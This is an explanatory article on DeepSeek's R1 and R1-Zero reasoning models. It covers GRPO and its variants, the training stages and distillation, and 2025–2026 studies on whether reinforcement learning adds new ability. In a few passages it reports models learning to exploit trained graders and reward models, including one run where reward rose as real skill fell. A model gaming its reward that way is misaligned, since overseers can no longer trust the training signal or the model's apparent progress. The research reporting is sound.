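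The paper describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was trained using only reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. A base model continues text and won't necessarily answer a question, so the researchers put each question into a fixed template. The template introduces a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, specifies one pair of markers for the reasoning and another for the answer, gives the question, and stops where the assistant should begin. It contains no advice on how to reason, because Guo and colleagues wanted to see what the model would develop without any.

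Such a template can greatly affect a model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model on five sets of maths problems. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 0.0% with R1's template. A training run that starts from this template can therefore show a large gain just by recovering the accuracy lost to the template, which is a reason for caution about some later attempts to reproduce R1-Zero.

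R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program checked accuracy. For maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that the program could compare it with the reference answer, and for programming problems the program ran a set of tests on the model's code. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between specified markers.

This limits the choice of questions. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It contained no mathematical proofs, because they are hard to check. Like STaR's filter, the accuracy reward accepts lucky guesses. This matters most for the science questions, which have four to eight options.

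DeepSeek did not use a trained grader for these questions, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training runs.

### One group of answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in 2024. ("Policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.) The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of the rest of the group.

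Suppose the model writes four responses to the pen problem, ending in 127, 132, 137 and 132. Leaving the format reward aside, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is

√[ (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 ] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433.

The advantage of a response is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. For the right response this is

(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73,

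and for each wrong one it is

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Training makes every token of the first response more likely and every token of the other three less likely. The change is three times as strong for the right response as for each wrong one. It doesn't depend on which step went wrong, so if the second response did everything correctly except subtract the loose pens, its good steps get the same −0.58 as the bad one. Over many groups this mostly averages out, because good steps appear more often in responses that reach the right answer.

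If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. Such a group provides no training signal about the question, although generating it takes as much compute as any other. These groups are common when questions are too hard or too easy. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a question, four responses will all be wrong 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and 16 responses 44% of the time. If it has a 95% chance, the responses will all be right equally often.

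The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), computes advantages with a second network, the value model, which estimates the eventual reward from an unfinished response. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. Estimating the reward is especially hard for long traces, because the model may later retract what it has written. In a DeepSeek test on MATH, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO therefore helps more by reducing computation and tuning than by improving final accuracy.

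### The full objective

For *G* responses to a question, the quantity that GRPO maximises in the R1 paper is the average of

(1/*G*) Σᵢ { min[ ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ ] − β*D*ᵢ }

over the training questions. *A*ᵢ is the advantage of response *i*, and ρᵢ is the probability that the current model gives to the response, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The two models differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and then made 16 updates with 512 responses each. By the second update, the model had already changed.

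The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which stops a few updates from changing the model too much. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the term for the right response grows until the response is 1.2 times as likely as before. The term then stays at 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08, so making the response even more likely gains nothing more from the same sample. For a wrong response, the downward push stops once the response is 0.8 times as likely as before. But if a wrong response becomes more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the full correction applies. DeepSeek used a far looser limit, ε = 10, in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues warn that a low value cuts off learning for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

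*D*ᵢ is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With *q*ᵢ for the response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one,

*D*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ − log *q*ᵢ − 1.

The penalty is zero if the two models give the response the same probability. If the current model makes the response twice as likely, *q*ᵢ is ½ and the penalty is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 ≈ 0.19. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by β = 0.001, so it was tiny next to advantages of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to its starting point.

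### Longer traces and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step, it generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for about 5.3 million responses in all. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with majority voting. Its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels of MATH rose from around 55% to 90%.

The responses grew longer throughout training, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. One intermediate version of the model, partway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned on its own to rethink.

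Some of this has simpler explanations. The word "wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped. Liu and colleagues also found phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in DeepSeek-V3-Base's responses to 500 MATH questions, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero produced more of these phrases, but the responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate. Training evidently made an existing pattern more common, and how far that counts as a new ability is a separate dispute.

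The base model may have learned the habit from other models' output. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining text included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models. To test whether the training depends on such text, DeepSeek applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. Traces from o1 can't have caused this gain, though it is much smaller than R1-Zero's.

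The R1-Zero run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. On the same basis, all of R1's training cost $294,000. Neither figure includes pretraining the base model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

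1. *A small set of readable examples.* R1-Zero wrote traces for thousands of questions, and the researchers kept those with right answers and a readable format. People and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, rewrote them in a conversational style. The base model then trained on them through supervised fine-tuning.
2. *Reinforcement learning on reasoning.* This used the same kind of rewards as R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language.
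3. *A much larger set of examples.* The stage 2 model wrote several responses to each question, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 with right answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on all of them.
4. *Reinforcement learning on everything.* Programs still checked the reasoning questions, while trained reward models scored general responses for helpfulness and safety.

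The next table shows the scores after each stage. LiveCodeBench contains recent programming problems, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 has another model judge answers to everyday requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
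| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The extra stages made R1 much better at following instructions and at everyday requests, and helped with programming. They did little for competition mathematics. R1 did worse than R1-Zero on GPQA and on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. Making the traces more readable seems to have lowered performance somewhat. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the traces in one language, left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

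R1 often writes "I" in its traces, while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no first-person pronoun. DeepSeek chose R1's first-person style in stage 1 because users liked it. Guo and colleagues caution that the style reflects their engineering and is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

R1 came close to the full version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against o1's 79.2%, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against o1's 75.7%. Its Codeforces rating was 2,029, against o1's 2,061.

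### Distillation or reinforcement learning for a small model

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models, using the 800,000 examples from stage 3 and no reinforcement learning. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score.

To test whether reinforcement learning alone could make a small model perform as well, the researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-32B on maths, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps.

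| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better on every test, by over 25 points on AIME. Reinforcement learning gives a small model one reward for a whole trace, whereas a trace from R1 gives it an example to learn from at every token and can include methods it might never have tried. But the comparison leaves out the training of R1 itself, a large model that had to go through reinforcement learning before it could be distilled. Guo and colleagues expect that progress beyond today's best models will need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

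In DeepSeek's early attempts, 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models had failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that size wasn't the only obstacle, since that model had been trained on far more mathematics. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely helped an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but helped much more after extra pretraining on maths.

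### Two methods DeepSeek gave up

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had first tried process reward models, but dropped them because steps are hard to define and label, and because the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, which then needs retraining. They still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but the benefit during training didn't justify the computation.

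The second failure was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The model marked its reasoning steps so that a search could explore different continuations, guided by a value model that estimated which were promising. The researchers planned to train both models on the solutions the search found, then repeat the process with the improved models. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves, so they capped the number explored at each point, which risked getting the search stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train, and the quality of the search depended on it. AlphaGo got stronger because its value model kept improving, but DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that with text.

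These reports come from one company's early experiments and include no scores, and Guo and colleagues say they don't show that the methods can't produce good reasoning models. The reports do explain why R1's recipe is so simple, since checking a final answer doesn't require defining a step or estimating how good an unfinished solution is.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Liu and colleagues pointed out that the usual form of GRPO can make responses longer even if reasoning does not improve, because it divides each response's contribution to the training objective by the number of tokens in it. R1-Zero's growing traces, which many researchers took as evidence of better reasoning, may therefore have had another cause.

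If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, then after the division each token of the short response gets −0.58/500, or −0.00116, and each token of the long one gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages the long response far less, and the model learns to make its wrong responses longer. The effect reverses for right responses, because each token of a short one gets more encouragement. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models*, a 2025 empirical study, concludes that training only on right responses would favour short ones and training only on wrong responses would favour long ones.

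Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different distortion. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, the standard deviation in a large group is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and dividing by it multiplies the question's influence by

1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

This factor is 2 for *p* = 0.5, about 3.3 for *p* = 0.1 and about 10 for *p* = 0.01. It is the derivative of 2 arcsin √*p*, so GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √*p*, while plain reinforcement learning maximises *p*, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The factor gives extra weight to rare successes on hard questions, but also to questions that the model has almost mastered, because it is the same for *p* = 0.99 as for *p* = 0.01.

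Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". The advantage is now the reward minus the mean, which in the pen example is +0.75 for the right response and −0.25 for each wrong one. A constant, such as the maximum length, replaces the length of the response. Up to a constant factor, these advantages are the same as those of RLOO, an older method that compares each reward with the average of the others in the group. RLOO gives 1 − 0 = 1 for the right response and 0 − ⅓ = −⅓ for each wrong one, which are 4/3 times the Dr. GRPO values.

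They tested the change on a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under both methods, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's responses kept growing. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy did not drop. So part of the growth in length comes with better answers, and the division by length produces the rest. The main comparison removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't measure their separate effects, but only the division by length treats long and short responses within a group differently.

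It is unclear how much of this applies to R1-Zero. The objective in the R1 paper doesn't divide by response length, although the usual GRPO formula does. The attempts to reproduce R1-Zero are more open to doubt. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by response length, which isn't part of PPO's formula. Some of the reports that long reasoning "emerges" came from experiments that used these implementations.

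Other researchers have since also dropped the division, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a continually updated survey, lists several such methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

### DAPO and the missing details

DeepSeek explained far more about R1 in its paper than OpenAI had about o1, but not enough for others to repeat the result easily. For *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University started from the same Qwen2.5-32B base model DeepSeek had used for its comparison with distillation. With plain GRPO, they reached only 30% on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47%. They then made five changes, one after another.

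| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41% |
| Weight all tokens in a group equally | 42% |
| Discard groups with equal rewards | 50% |

Each row includes the changes above it, so the gain from any one of them might differ in another order.

The first and third changes concern responses that are too long. A response cut off at the limit has no final answer, so it received the same penalty as a wrong one even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring such responses removed this noise from the reward. The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

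The clipping limit affects how varied the model's responses are. With ε = 0.2, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops it, while a token at 90% can rise to near certainty. Common choices become fixed and unusual ones never become likely, until the responses in a group are almost identical. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.

Weighting tokens equally deals with the length bias differently from Dr. GRPO. It means dividing the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so a long wrong response no longer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. The change added only one point of accuracy, but *DAPO* reports steadier training and healthier growth in response length.

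The largest gain came from discarding groups whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. The system keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions with mixed results. Without this step, a growing share of each batch would be wasted as the model improves and answers more questions correctly every time. The extra sampling takes more computation, but the run still reached the same accuracy sooner.

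Reaching the final 50% took half as many training steps as DeepSeek needed to reach 47%. The training also omitted the penalty for drifting from the reference model, on the grounds that a model learning to write long traces should end up far from where it began. The 50% is still well below the 72.6% that the same base model reached by imitating R1.

### Tools, long tasks and answers no program can check

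R1 could not use a search engine or calculator while it reasoned. Guo and colleagues expected the next version to fix this, because it isn't hard to build a training environment with tools. In such an environment, the model writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The reward still depends on how the task ends.

Training is slower on tasks whose results take longer to check. A program can compare two numbers instantly, but testing a change to a large piece of software takes time, and training has to wait for the result. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of real bug reports, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On AIME, where the training had been extensive, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. Guo and colleagues suggested running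 the software tests in the background while training continued. By September 2026, Pachocki was describing reasoning models that operate computers, collaborate with people and with each other, and carry out research projects.

For many tasks, no program can check the result. If there is a short reference answer, another model can judge whether the response matches it, and DeepSeek found this robust for answers of up to a sentence. Writing has no reference answer, so R1's last stage used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, with DeepSeek-V3 judging which response in each pair was better. This again led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces problems. DeepSeek limited the damage by using these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Later attempts to bring verifiable rewards to such tasks include *Writing-Zero* (2025).

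Companies now also reward good conduct this way. According to Pachocki, another model usually evaluates the actions of the model being trained against a written specification of how it should behave. This works very well on average, but it can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. Pachocki also writes that current algorithms generally improve abilities faster when they are easy to measure, as one would expect if the most reliable rewards come from programs.

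These extensions make it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning trace, as OpenAI has tried to do since o1. A model that works with tools and other agents mixes its reasoning with messages and commands. Pachocki writes that many of these have to be supervised, which blurs the boundary between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. DeepSeek based R1's helpfulness reward only on the final answer, but its rewards for safety and for keeping to one language also covered the reasoning.

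## Whether the training adds new ability, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made R1-Zero five times as accurate on AIME 2024 without any worked solutions. Researchers disagree about where such gains come from. According to the sharpening hypothesis, the base model could already write these solutions but seldom did, and RLVR only makes them common. According to the new-ability hypothesis, training also leads to solutions that the base model would not have found in any realistic number of attempts. If the sharpening hypothesis is right, RLVR will stop helping once a model can solve in one try the problems its base model solves in hundreds. Further progress would have to come from pretraining or a stronger teacher.

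### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from. They used pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in *k* tries. The trained models scored higher with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds.

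In mathematics, the comparison covered Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each paired with a version trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. It used six tests, with up to 1,024 tries per problem on AIME 2024. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. The model from *DAPO* and one from the group behind Dr. GRPO started out nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. Programming problems and maths questions with images showed the same pattern.

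Training can make a model better at some questions and worse at others. On a hypothetical two-question test, for example, a base model might answer question A correctly 10% of the time and question B 2% of the time. After training, it might answer A correctly 90% of the time but never answer B correctly.

| Tries per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
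| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve one question that the base model could, no matter how many answers it generates.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and, as training progressed, tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
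|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, the first 150 steps raised the score with one try by 14.9 points and lowered the score with 256 tries by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised the one-try score by 3.2 points and lowered the 256-try score by 4.4. The loss can be avoided, at least early in training. In a comparison of six algorithms, which uses GRPO's figures from step 150, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 tries. Part of the later loss comes from less varied responses, but raising the trained model's temperature to restore the variety closed only some of the gap.

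The trained models also solved few problems that their base models hadn't. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of them.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text, and found that the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. This is weaker evidence than the crossover because it covers only two problems and perplexity averages over all the tokens. If a 1,000-token response contains one decisive token that the base model would pick once in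 a thousand tries, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

By contrast, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model distilled by fine-tuning on R1's traces stayed well above its base model at every *k* tested, so the test can detect new ability when training adds it.

### Lucky answers and longer training

A program that guesses at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers has a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries, so a high pass@k on AIME doesn't necessarily mean that a model can solve the problems.

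Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model from *DAPO*. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. On MATH-500 and an easier contest, the base model also soon solved the problems with correct reasoning, and on Minerva the training made no difference. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to training data that contained only maths problems with whole-number answers.

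Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. They looked at the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model had solved, leaving out those that were easy to guess and one unclear case. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the remaining six problems, and the trained model had one for four of six. People are better judges than a small model, but a dozen problems are too few to settle much. The automatic judge covered far more solutions but sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts. It also had to reject incomplete reasoning, which may have counted against a base model that skips steps.

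Wen and colleagues add a theorem. Suppose a fifth of a model's traces are sound, sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation 0.44, so GRPO's average advantage is

(0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ +1.5 for sound traces and (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ −0.4 for flawed ones.

Rewarding answers alone therefore favours sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. This explains how RLVR can improve reasoning that nobody grades. The theorem is still consistent with sharpening, because it describes how sound traces become more common when the model already writes some.

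Programming gives better evidence, since code seldom passes a full set of tests by luck, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained one on LiveCodeBench when given enough tries. Wen and colleagues cite 2025 work on AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained on maths and code, which reported significant gains up to 1,024 tries and a lasting lead on a later version of the benchmark.

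The amount and variety of training may explain some of the disagreement. ProRL (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", suggests that earlier studies may have trained on a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns after training but also reported a loss on pass@k. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) points to ProRL's gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly. Together, these accounts suggest that longer training can help a model solve more problems of unfamiliar kinds, but may still reduce the range of familiar problems it can solve.

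### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using increasingly useless rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before the training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
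| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. Qwen's gains from such rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. On that test, the useless rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

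Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. After training with coin tosses or wrong answers as the reward, the share with code rose to around 90% or more. But if both accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so writing code more often can't account for the whole 21-point gain.

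Rewards assigned by coin toss should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to GRPO's clipping, which sets limits at 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. Clipping tends to lower the probability when it rises above the upper limit and raise it when it falls below the lower one. For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping can only raise its probability. As a result, whatever the model already tended to write becomes more common.

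Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen improved because its training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. On a benchmark from May 2025, it completed none. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

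They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 was recovery from an unsuitable prompt format, as Liu and colleagues had found with R1's template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar complaint about several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model gets a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

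Memory can't be the full explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem, and assigned each reward by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Random tokens and coin tosses contain no mathematics, so the models must have had most of this ability beforehand. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a third position, in which the clipping effect is too small to matter and a strong enough model of any family can gain. It calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

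A rise in single-try accuracy, however large, doesn't show that a model has gained new ability. The contamination findings also weaken the case for sharpening, because Qwen had partly memorised several of the tests on which base models overtook trained ones, and 256 tries give a model many chances to produce a memorised answer.

### Habits the base model brings

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why the same training works much better on some models than on others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

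The Qwen base model already checked its results, backtracked from failed attempts, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than the Llama one. To test whether these habits caused the difference in results, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples filled with placeholder text of the same length left it at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone didn't help. Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama evidently learned how to search from the examples and how to reach right answers from the reinforcement learning.

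Writing a phrase such as "Let's recheck" helps only if the model can then carry out the check. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) studied a small OLMo2 model late in its training on GSM8K. Responses containing such phrases succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. The gap may partly be because the model rechecks when a problem is hard. But further pretraining on text containing these phrases made the model use them more and succeed more often after using them, which suggests that it previously couldn't follow through on a check.

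These experiments fit the sharpening view in one respect, since training amplifies habits that sometimes work and can't reward a habit that never appears. They don't show whether a model with the right habits can go on to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

One could also look for new ability inside the network. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) tracked the path that a model's internal vectors follow from token to token as it writes. The study measured how direct this path is by dividing the straight-line distance between its ends by the distance travelled. Longer paths are automatically less direct, and models write longer traces for harder problems, so the study removed the effect of length before comparing.

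In competitive programming, reasoning models then took more direct paths on harder problems (a median correlation of +0.41), while matched ordinary models showed almost no relationship (−0.04). The difference was smaller in maths (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent in logic puzzles (+0.26 against +0.24). Reasoning training therefore seems to change more than length, at least for code. But five of the six reasoning models had learned from a stronger model's traces, which Yue and colleagues agree can add ability. The sixth, QwQ-32B, had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Taking an unusual path also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained a new skill.

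### Skills made up for the experiment

Nobody knows exactly what data Qwen or Llama was pretrained on, so researchers have turned to artificial tasks, where they control the training data. Many of these experiments test whether a model can combine skills it learned separately.

The two hypotheses are hardest to tell apart when a problem requires combining many steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in a million tries. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 36% of the time, even though it could already do each step before training.

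*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues that tests this with invented functions on strings of letters. Suppose *g* replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet and *f* moves the first letter to the end. Then *g* turns "cat" into "dbu", and *f* turns "dbu" into "bud". The model first learned such functions one at a time, without seeing them combined. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the skill carried over to new settings. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses the experiment's 24 functions, with prompts that give the functions' names but not their definitions.

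Later experiments found limits. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained small algebra problems together. When the model had first seen two-part worked examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When it had seen only single problems, the same training achieved nothing, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues.

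Much of the difference probably comes from how often the model succeeds at the start. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. When nearly every response fails, GRPO has few successes to compare with the failures. A supervised warm-up on combined examples reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half as much training text as the direct attempt. Training on each operation separately isn't a reliable substitute for training on combined examples. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate operations often improved those operations without helping on tasks that combined them, while training on the combined tasks generally helped with both.

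Countdown also gives evidence of recombination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted solutions by the order in which they combine the numbers. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and use arrangements they had not practised, though they remained unreliable on some lopsided arrangements.

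Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating the hypotheses, because they also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters only on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO on problems of different difficulty. They counted a solution only if every step was right, which excludes correct answers reached through wrong steps.

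On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training improved single-try accuracy but never pass@128, as expected under the sharpening hypothesis. The base model could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. Training on these did raise pass@128, both on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed to solve in 128 tries. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't reliably produce such gains.

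Reinforcement learning still depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up none or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to carry reasoning over to the second setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

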